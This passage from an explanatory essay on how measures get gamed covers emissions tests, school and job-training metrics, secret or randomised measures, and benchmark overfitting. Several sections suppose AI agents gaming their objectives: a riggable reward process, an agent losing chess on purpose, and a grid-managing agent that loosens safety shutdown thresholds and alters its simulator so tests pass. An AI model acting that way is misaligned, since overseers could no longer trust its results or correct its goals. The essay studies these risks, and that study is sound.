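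The Commission caught the problem early because it could compare the declared and measured values for the same car. Once it used measured values, manufacturers no longer gained by declaring a higher figure. This alone could not stop them from running the test wastefully, so the test conditions also mattered.

The new test brought official figures closer to reality. Fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about a fifth more than their official values. Some of the remaining gap is due to weather and driving style rather than gaming. But plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official values, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed.

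Organisations benefit from a low starting point when they will be judged on their progress from it. Heckman and colleagues note that pressure to show continuous improvement in US job training gave agencies a reason to perform worse early on. The Soviet ratchet rewarded similar restraint every year. Holding back can bring a larger gain when a new measure is introduced, because a single baseline may determine targets for a decade. A weak first year also makes later results look like progress, as can happen when schools adopt an unfamiliar test.

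### Closing a loophole or moving it

| Change | Gaming it reduced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day limit in US job training | Keeping failures on the books for years | Timing departures within the 90 days, until the measure changed in 1990 |
| Three-month follow-up, 1990 | Timing departures | Help that stopped after week 13, reported by 1994 |
| Lithuanian citation rules, 2010 | Claiming top scores for articles in home journals | Inflated citations, reported by 2011 |
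| Suspended journals, 2015 | Publishing in home journals with inflated citations | A move to foreign journals, clear by 2019 |
| Progress 8, 2016 | Concentrating on borderline pupils | Filling slots with qualifications that count, from the start |
| New car emissions test, 2017 | Exploiting loose test rules | Overstated emissions, reported within a year |

The most effective changes removed a choice that organisations had been using to game the measure. Training centres could no longer delay a trainee's departure for years, and car manufacturers could no longer set the baseline by declaring its value. Lithuania's citation rules were less effective because universities still ran the journals and could influence who cited them.

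Revisions also helped when they removed the point at which a small change earned a large reward. Progress 8 replaced a pass mark with an average, so no group of pupils counted much more than another towards a school's score. Counting weeks worked had a similar effect in job training. The 90-day limit and the measure of employment in week 13 each still made results depend on a single date, and staff organised their work around it.

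A school can still game an average by changing which pupils and qualifications go into it, just as a training centre can choose its trainees. Progress 8 reduced the gaming of one part of the calculation but did not prevent these other methods. Preventing them requires separate rules, such as counting pupils who have left.

How quickly people gamed a new measure depended partly on how much they had to learn. Car manufacturers knew the new test before it began and could calculate how much a high baseline would benefit them, so they overstated their baselines almost immediately. Lithuanian universities needed about four years to get their journals into the database, so a single check one year after the measure was introduced would have missed their gaming, though it would have caught the manufacturers'.

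## How often a measure must change, and toward what

The authorities described so far mostly changed a measure after someone noticed a fault in it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) derives a more exact rule for when to change an objective and what the new one should contain. Its model describes a person instructing a powerful AI system, but it fits any case in which someone rewards only part of what they care about.

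### Objectives that leave something out

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. An agent changes the world on this person's behalf, but its objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

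The agent gains nothing from attributes omitted from its objective, so it takes resources from them whenever this increases the included attributes. These trades may be worthwhile at first, but as the included attributes grow, further gains add less value or use more resources, while the omitted attributes shrink. The agent keeps trading because the loss does not affect its objective. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

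That outcome might still be better than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something stronger: any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below whatever level one cares to name. This needs two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.
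- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

### A worked example

This example uses their value function and resource limit, with a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic. Value is the sum of the four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. The website starts with revenue at 1, engagement and diversity at 3, and well-being at 9, which uses all the resources and gives a value of 16.

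Suppose the objective names only revenue, and the agent takes from well-being for as long as it can:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Revenue catches up with engagement and diversity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| Revenue equals well-being | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| The gain is gone | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
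| Well-being runs out | 9.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Everything else runs out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At the start, a small cut in well-being raises revenue by about nine times as much. When both are at 6.4, revenue rises only as much as well-being falls, so their total stops rising. The designers should switch objectives by then. By the time revenue reaches 9, the agent is losing well-being nine times as fast as it gains revenue.

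Switching too early loses less value than switching too late. Switching 2.6 points early, when revenue is 3.8, loses 0.8 of value, while switching 2.6 points late, when revenue is 9, loses 2.8.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell choose the next objective using each attribute's "sensitivity", which is roughly how much value a little more of the attribute adds per unit of resources it uses. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the scarcest attribute always has the highest sensitivity. At the switch, sensitivity is about 0.17 for engagement and diversity and 0.08 for revenue and well-being, so the new objective should include engagement and diversity. If the agent takes resources equally from revenue and well-being, the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Including only engagement would be riskier, because the agent might take the resources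 from diversity.

### Conditions for guaranteed improvement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision improves total value if, as well as some technical conditions on the value function and resource limit, three things hold:

- The objective always names the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment.
- The agent wastes nothing, so it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a named one.
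- The agent moves slowly relative to the revisions.

If the objective is revised every δ, an agent that moves at a speed of at most ε can travel at most εδ between revisions. The pace condition requires that distance to stay within the region where gains on the current objective are also gains in value. If revenue on the website rises by one point a month, total value starts to fall after a little over five months and returns to its starting level after eight. With an agent ten times as fast, these times shrink to about 16 days and 24 days.

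Those figures assume that the agent takes only from well-being, but the designers may not control which attribute it takes from. Once revenue reaches 3, it is no scarcer than engagement or diversity. If the agent then raises revenue to 4 by cutting diversity to 1.4, the total falls from 17.5 to 17.0. Designers who can name only one attribute lose the guarantee at this point. If they can name three, they can reward revenue, engagement and diversity together, and the agent can take only from well-being to increase them.

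Without the no-waste condition, an agent could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue and still score higher on its objective. However soon the designers stepped in, the damage could already exceed the gain, so the choice with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and add the no-waste condition to get a more useful one.

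Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to reach the best possible state. Each objective includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent must hold all the others constant. On the website, the designers would start by rewarding revenue and well-being together. The agent stops by itself when both are at 6.4, because the objective now includes the loss of well-being. Pairing revenue with engagement next brings both to 5, and then pairing well-being with diversity does the same. The total rises from 16 to 18.8, then 19.4, then 20, and switching late does no harm. But they accept that it is hard to make an agent protect attributes that its objective omits.

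The model also assumes that the named attributes are measured accurately. It therefore covers the English eye department that took appointments from follow-up patients to see new ones sooner, but not the hospitals that classed trolleys as beds. Naming a neglected attribute next would bring effort back to it but would not stop anyone from faking the new number.

### When a fixed measure is good enough

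Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem about fixed objectives is weaker than it looks, because real floors may not be low enough. Suppose the website starts with all four attributes at 2, for a total value of 8, and has plenty of unused resources. Rewarding revenue forever ends at a value of 10, far below the possible 20 but better than doing nothing. The compactness condition also excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a narrow objective can do harm when value has such a limit too.

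Neth proposes a different condition: pursuing an objective to the end makes things worse if some attribute outside the objective is above its floor today and every achievable world with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The website in the table is worth 16 today and fails the condition, because a world with no well-being could be worth up to 17.3, yet rewarding revenue alone still lowers its value to 10.

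A fixed measure can work perfectly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies measures by how the average value of the goal changes as scores rise. In the worst class, that average falls to the goal's minimum. In the best, the goal stays positively correlated with the score and its average rises to the maximum, so there is no reason to replace the measure.

### Knowing what is being neglected

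Neth's main objection to changing the objective is that the rule requires too much information. The designers have to know the level of every attribute and how much each one currently matters, which means measuring true value. If they could do that, it is not clear why they would need a simplified objective.

One possible answer is that people can sometimes measure occasionally what they cannot measure continuously. The experiment on US job training did estimate the programme's real effect on earnings, but it took longer than managers later needed to adapt to new measures, so an audit that slow cannot satisfy the pace condition.

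Neth suggests a less demanding rule. Designers stop when total value starts to fall, construct a better objective and try again. Designers who could see only the website's total value would stop soon after revenue passed 6.4, but they would not learn which attribute to name next. The rule also does not guarantee improvement, since a bad objective may do harm from the start. Neth also notes that harm can take time to appear, and that total value can fall for reasons unrelated to the agent.

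### Agents that plan for the revision

An agent in the model pursues its current objective and ignores the next one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their solution depends on the agent not hindering revisions. But if the next objective depends on what the agent does now, the agent may have a reason to influence how that objective is chosen.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will become whatever a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that the child cannot change, and the process is uninfluenceable.

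Choosing the objective at random does not necessarily help. In another of their examples, an agent normally earns a reward for winning at chess, and a coin flip decides whether it plays white or black. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards to earn one when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, but the agent can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

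Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule is open to this kind of influence because it chooses the next objective from the current state of the world. An agent that can affect how scarce an attribute looks can affect what it will be rewarded for. Soviet managers and European car manufacturers did something similar when they adjusted this year's results to get an easier target later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes defining the incentive by comparing the objective that will most likely result if the system acts optimally with the one that would most likely have resulted without its influence. If the two differ, the system has an incentive to steer toward the first.

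People have more reason to plan ahead when a measure is revised often. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) examine this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* They cite ride-share drivers who acted with the next price in mind rather than the current one. The drivers logged off together so that the pricing software would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

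Revising a measure quickly can leave both sides better off. In one of their models, a measurer predicts an outcome from features that people can inflate by up to 2 units. If the measurer revises its formula slowly, people take the formula as given and inflate by the full 2. If it revises quickly, it soon responds to inflation by putting less weight on the inflated features, so people do best by stopping at 1. In a simple version of the model, people's benefit rises from 0.4 to 0.5 when revision is quick, and the measurer's extra error falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

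Zrnic and colleagues give a reason to revise often even when people anticipate the revisions. However, their model treats everyone being measured as a single player. A person who thinks their own inflation will not affect the formula would still inflate by 2, and the drivers had to coordinate. The measurer also changes only the weights on the same features, so the result may not extend to switching from one attribute to another.

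### Wrong weights and too many loopholes

Even an objective that names every attribute can fail if it weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an agent that runs a restaurant and values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. On the website, an objective that weights revenue nine times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads to about 9.8 for revenue and 1.1 for each of the others, a total of 13.1 compared with the original 16. A revision therefore has to correct the weights as well as the list of attributes.

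Cross and colleagues also show that an objective can closely match true value in almost every state of the world and still lead to the worst possible state, because it gives that state the highest score. Such an objective exists however rare the mismatches are. They don't show that anyone is likely to choose one, and they describe the one they construct as not particularly natural.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must provide to make a fixed objective safe. They imagine a very capable coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can fix any one fault after finding it, but there are too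 many possible faults to list in advance. Under their assumptions, a safe objective for such an agent could require millions or billions of terabytes. The estimate depends heavily on how much the agent can infer about one outcome from another, and they model this inference only in a simplified way.

They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can make even a crude objective useful. Similarly, a designer who cannot revise more often can help meet the pace condition by slowing the agent down, so that it does less between revisions. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to reduce how much a designer must specify at the start, because the designer can correct the agent while watching it act. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

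## Keeping the measure secret or unpredictable

People can prepare for a new measure if they know about it in advance. European car manufacturers did so with the new emissions test, and some English hospitals brought in extra staff for the week when the ministry measured waiting times. If the ministry had chosen the week at random and kept it secret, the hospitals would have had to pay for extra staff all year to do the same.

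*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts Jeremy Bentham's 1830 argument that candidates for the civil service would study every subject equally if they could not know which part the examiners would test. The paper also describes how American law schools responded to the ranking formula published by the magazine U.S. News. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise that group's median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

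### Three ways to conceal a measure

An organisation can keep its measure secret, pick one of several measures at random, or choose the measure after the work is done. Manheim discusses all three and finds that each has drawbacks.

People can't target a secret measure, so if they understand the goal, their best guess at how to earn the reward is to pursue that goal. If they don't, the rewards seem arbitrary and don't motivate them. Over time, people also work out the measure by seeing who gets rewarded. Managers who are judged by the results may have a reason to leak the details.

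An organisation that chooses its measure at random can publish every candidate measure and hide only which one will count. Gaming any one of them then brings a smaller reward on average. But randomly chosen weights will usually fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may work less hard when they can't tell how their work will be rewarded. Random choice also lets an organisation assign different measures to different groups and compare the results.

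Choosing the measure after the work is done lets the organisation see what people did and discard a measure that they gamed. Manheim advises leaving only part of the choice open, such as the weights, because a completely free choice is often just used to justify a decision someone has already made. Choosing afterwards also gives the people who choose a power they can abuse, and the feedback comes too late to guide the work.

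Unpredictability deters gaming only if those who try it and fail lose something. Lithuania's unpredictable journal suspensions had a limited effect partly because universities apparently lost little by submitting an article that earned nothing.

### A coin toss between two measures

Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. The employer wants workers to balance two tasks. Each worker finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The following example simplifies their model.

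A worker has 12 hours to split between an easy task and a hard one. A unit of output takes one hour on the easy task and two hours on the hard one. The employer needs both, so the value of the work depends on whichever output is smaller.

If the employer announces a payment of 1 per unit for both tasks, the worker does 12 units of the easy task and none of the hard one. Paying double for the hard task would make this worker willing to do both. But other workers find that task easier, and they would do only that task and earn double for it. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because each worker picks the one that pays double for the task they find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced contracts with a fixed rate for each task can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

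Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss at the end will decide which task earns 1 per unit, and that the other will earn nothing. The worker's choice depends on their attitude to risk:

| Attitude to risk | Easy units | Hard units | Possible pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 12 | 0 | 12 or 0 | 6 |
| Mildly averse | 8 | 2 | 8 or 2 | 5 |
| More averse | 6 | 3 | 6 or 3 | 4.5 |
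| Extremely averse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Moving an hour to the hard task gives up one easy unit for half a hard unit, which lowers average pay by 0.25. A worker who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average and never makes that trade. A risk-averse worker makes it as insurance against earning nothing. The mildly averse worker in the table values pay at its square root, so doing only the easy task is worth (√12 + √0)/2 = 1.73, while the mixture of 8 and 2 is worth (√8 + √2)/2 = 2.12. (The more averse worker values pay at its logarithm.)

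For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the coin toss is equivalent to an announced payment of one half per unit on each task. If both tasks took the same time, every division of the hours would earn 6 on average, so the pay would give this worker no reason to balance them. Similarly, for a policy trained to maximise its average reward, switching at random between two scores encourages balance no more than rewarding their average would.

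The two possible pay rules also have to differ enough. Suppose the task the coin toss doesn't pick still earns half pay. Doing only the easy task earns 12 if the toss picks the easy task and 6 if it picks the hard one. Giving up two easy units for one hard unit earns 10.5 or 6, which is no better in either case, so even the most cautious worker won't make that trade.

The risk has a price. The mildly averse worker's gamble pays 5 on average but is worth only as much as a certain 4.5, so the employer may have to pay more to attract anyone. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced contract is better for the employer in any of these situations:

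- The employer knows which task each worker finds easier.
- Workers find both tasks equally easy, and the errors in measuring them are not perfectly correlated.
- Workers are too tolerant of risk to do both tasks under the coin toss.
- The employer's need for balance is no stronger than the workers' preference for one task.

If balance matters enough to the employer, the coin toss is better when workers only slightly prefer one task. It is also better when workers are very averse to risk and performance is measured accurately, or when the measurement errors are tiny or nearly identical for both tasks. As these conditions approach their extremes, the employer does about as well as if it knew which task each worker preferred.

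Letting the employer choose the pay rule after the work is done can work even better than a coin toss. In the example, an employer who wants to save money will always pay for the smaller output. A worker who expects this will produce 4 units of each, even if indifferent to risk, because any other split would reduce the smaller output. In the full model, too, the employer's choice produces more balance than a coin toss and exposes workers to less risk. But the employer must stick to one of the two pay rules and not invent a third that pays even less.

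### Announcing what a test will cover

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing students with deterring drivers from speeding. A test can't cover a whole subject, just as police can't watch every road, so testers and police must both decide whether to announce what they will check. In Lazear's model, the better choice depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring.

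In a hypothetical course with 100 topics, a student takes a test that covers 10 of them and gains 5 points for each tested topic they know. If the school keeps the tested topics secret, each topic has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, so learning any one topic is worth 0.5 points on average.

| Topics the school announces | Learned if each costs 0.3 | Learned if each costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
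| The exact 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A list of 20, of which 10 will appear | 20 | 20 |

Secrecy is best for the student who learns easily, but it makes the struggling student give up. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the work hard, which for struggling students means announcing exactly what the test requires. A possible compromise, shown in the last row, is to announce a list somewhat longer than the test. The struggling student then learns more than if only the exact topics were announced, because each topic is still likely enough to be tested that it is worth learning.

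Neither student has to be averse to risk. Secrecy works on the first student because every topic is worth learning even at one-in-ten odds. In the coin-toss example, however, an hour on the hard task always earned less on average than an hour on the easy one, so only aversion to risk could justify working on the hard task.

Police face a similar choice about how thinly to spread their patrols. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) finds that the best strategy can include random, intermittent periods of heavy policing. Belgian traffic data support some implications of the theory.

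### A phone-based score in Kenya

Many lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. In 2018 an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to use it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants according to its predictions of traits such as income or intelligence.

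The researchers had already recorded these traits, so they had an audit measure. Nobody becomes richer by sending fewer texts, so changing phone habits to look richer was gaming. The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, and the app recorded their normal behaviour.
2. In other weeks it paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which revealed how easily people could change it.
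3. In the final weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that the participant was a high earner.

In the final part, the researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary scoring rule or to one designed to account for expected manipulation. They also randomly chose who would see the rule. People who saw it were shown what each behaviour would earn and could try different amounts in a calculator. The others knew only the trait and the possible reward.

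The ordinary rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. These weights came from normal behaviour, in which high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. But texts are easy to manipulate. In the second part of the experiment, the number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

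Björkegren and colleagues assume that people change a behaviour until the effort of changing it further equals the reward. The predicted change is β/c, where β is the behaviour's weight in the rule and c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. With c at about 0.035 for outgoing texts, the ordinary rule should lead a typical person to send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The alternative rule reduced the weight on outgoing texts to −0.107, which should cut them by only about three. It also dropped incoming texts, put a small negative weight on evening texts, and kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder to manipulate.

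If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the designers could correct every score by the same amount. But the researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability can change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th, so a low number of texts partly reflects skill at gaming rather than income.

The next table shows the typical error, which is the root-mean-square difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual trait. The figures combine all the traits.

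| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Also switching to the alternative limited the increase to 9.3%, so the better design removed 59% of the error that disclosure added. These estimates are imprecise. The 9.3% has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and for income alone the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance.

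Disclosure also helped people to game the rule by changing their behaviour in the direction it rewarded. When people could see the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes were in that direction, compared with 38.5% when it was secret. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

Both rules were more accurate when kept secret, and the redesigned rule had only a small advantage in that case, which could be due to chance. Redesigning the rule therefore mattered most when people knew how it worked. But the experiment tested secrecy under favourable conditions, because nobody faced a secret rule for a trait after seeing a disclosed rule for the same trait, whereas lenders cannot control what borrowers already know. Phone use also predicted the traits weakly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so even the best rule made large errors.

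### When the secret gets out

A determined person can learn a secret rule by testing it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Manheim thinks secrecy works better if an organisation uses a measure once and then changes it, as schools do when they write a new exam each year. AI benchmarks with hidden test questions rely on secrecy too. But people who know what kinds of questions usually appear still have an advantage.

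Companies often combine secrecy with retraining, which means re-estimating the rule from recent behaviour. Each new rule fits people's behaviour under the previous one, so it can fail as soon as they adapt to the new one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to manipulate. The original rule gave that behaviour a weight of about 3. After people gamed it, retraining cut the weight to almost zero and shifted weight to the other two behaviours. People then gamed those, and the next retraining restored the original weight. The squared error swung between about 4,200 and 1,500 in the early rounds, compared with about 7 for a rule designed to account for manipulation.

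The researchers chose those numbers to illustrate a severe case. In their simulation with the Kenyan data, retraining almost matched the alternative rule after about four rounds, but then began to get worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original. Repeated replacement can therefore help for a while and then do harm, even when each new rule looks accurate on the data used to build it.

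Retraining also depends on someone noticing the gaming. An earlier version of the Kenya paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), points out that a social media company might take years to discover that foreign actors had gamed its ranking of posts.

### Fairness and knowing what to do

Choosing the measure at random can treat equally useful people very differently. Suppose two mildly risk-averse workers in the coin-toss example find opposite tasks easy. One produces 8 units of the first task and 2 of the second, and the other does the reverse. The employer values their work equally, but after the toss one earns 8 and the other earns 2. Their pay would even out over many tosses, but a school can lose its funding, or a borrower can be refused a loan, after a single draw.

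An organisation can answer part of this objection by publishing the candidate measures and their odds, and by letting an outsider make the draw. People then know how the system works but not which measure it will use this time. Explaining the system is harder when the rule is fully secret, and European data-protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. The Kenyan results weaken the case for full secrecy, since disclosure did much less harm under a better rule.

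Concealment does more harm when people need the measure to learn what good work is. Hiding the Kenyan formula deprived nobody of useful guidance, because people don't raise their income by changing their phone habits. Students who know what an exam covers, however, may learn something worth knowing. A school can publish the syllabus and examples of good answers while keeping the questions secret, so that students know what to learn but not which parts they could safely skip.

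## Fresh test sets and the limits of reuse

Many AI benchmarks keep their test questions or answers secret, but developers usually see a score each time they submit a model, and each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A developer who keeps every change that raised the last score will keep some that help only on those particular questions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that models built with knowledge of earlier test results are no longer independent of the test data. The test score then tends to overstate how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. Unlike contamination, it can happen even if no test question gets into the training data.

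### How scores give away answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no skill at the task. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list was slightly lucky, so its answer to any one question is right slightly more than half the time. The majority vote combines these small advantages. These are the approximate scores to expect:

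| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71% |

On new questions, the best list and the majority vote would both score about 50%.

The attacker can write all the random lists before seeing any score, so the best single list benefits only from luck. The majority vote is adaptive because it depends on the earlier scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates for a test with n questions and k submissions. If developers choose every model in advance, the largest error in the scores grows like √(log k / n). If they adapt to earlier scores, it can grow like √(k/n).

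These rates leave out constants, so they show how error grows but not its exact size. For 10,000 questions and 100 submissions, the error is about 2 points without adaptation and 10 points with it. With 10,000 submissions, it is about 3 points without adaptation and 100 points with it, so in the worst case an adaptive score may be meaningless. The gains in the table are smaller, but the majority vote's gain grows at about the predicted rate, roughly tripling each time the number of lists rises tenfold.

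Some real tests have had far more submissions than questions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With those numbers, even the rate for models chosen in advance gives an error of about 30 points. The theory therefore could not rule out an error that large, though the actual errors may have been smaller.

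### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each submission with the best score so far and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best score.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best score so far is 80%. If a new model scores 80.6%, the leaderboard stays at 80%, so its developer can't tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. A score of 81.3% raises the leaderboard only to 81%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

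With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many models people submit, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n questions, the error grows no faster than the cube root of log k / n. For 10,000 questions, this bound is about 8 points at 100 submissions and 10 points at 10,000. The Ladder's advantage over an ordinary leaderboard is therefore small at first but becomes very large as submissions accumulate.

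Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that calculates its margin from the statistical noise in the scores. They attacked a leaderboard that used 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random lists. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, the ranking hardly changed, so honest competitors would have lost little.

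One weakness of the Ladder is that a competitor may open several accounts and combine the feedback from each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error fixed.

### Why reuse did little harm to older benchmarks

By 2019 researchers had been competing on the same image benchmarks for almost ten years, often developing their models on the images they used to report results. If adaptive overfitting were severe in practice, these benchmarks should have shown it.

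In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues in effect refreshed the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify the main object in a photograph. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 points.

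Chance could account for only about 1 point of that fall. The two main explanations left are that developers had adapted to the old photographs, which would suggest gaming, or that the new photographs were harder. To test these, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Developers of newer models had more time to adapt, so adaptation should have made the accuracy of those models fall further. Instead, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell by 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while that of the best model fell by 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed.

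When the researchers used only the easiest of the new photographs, scores also returned almost exactly to their original level. Most of the fall therefore seems to be due to the new test being harder. But their comparison would miss adaptation that had inflated every model's score equally.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by studying Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winners. The study compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no adaptive overfitting. Even among the top submissions, any effect was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or ones that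 the organisers had not split at random.

The worst-case adaptive rate would have allowed far more overfitting. It is about 64 points for one competition, run by the insurer Allstate, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples. But Kaggle competitors had little reason to inflate the public score, because the private score decided the prizes. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary development, but weaker evidence about developers who gain from the reused score itself.

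Blum and Hardt suggest one reason ordinary development does so little harm. Developers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score.

Mania and colleagues add that most models resemble one another. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing a near-copy of an earlier model reveals little new about the test, so a thousand similar submissions cause less overfitting than a thousand random ones.

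### Benchmarks with many criteria

Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting separate scores can weaken the protection developers gain by attending only to new records.

Suppose three models have these error rates:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
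|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the leaderboard reports only new records for the average, developers learn almost nothing from the third model. But someone who cares mostly about coding would rank that model first, so a leaderboard that serves this person has to report its score. With many criteria, a large share of submissions can be best under some weighting, and developers learn more about the hidden questions from each score reported.

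Allouah and Duchi calculate how many questions a test needs to keep the error below a fixed level, whatever developers do. With a single score or any fixed number of criteria, that number grows like log k, though each added criterion can multiply it. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the required number of questions grows like √k. Hiding the scores and naming only the best model for each weighting of the criteria does not remove the need for these extra questions.

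The difference affects how long a test can last. With a single score and a mechanism like the Ladder, doubling the number of questions roughly squares the number of submissions the test can support, but with enough criteria, it only quadruples that number.

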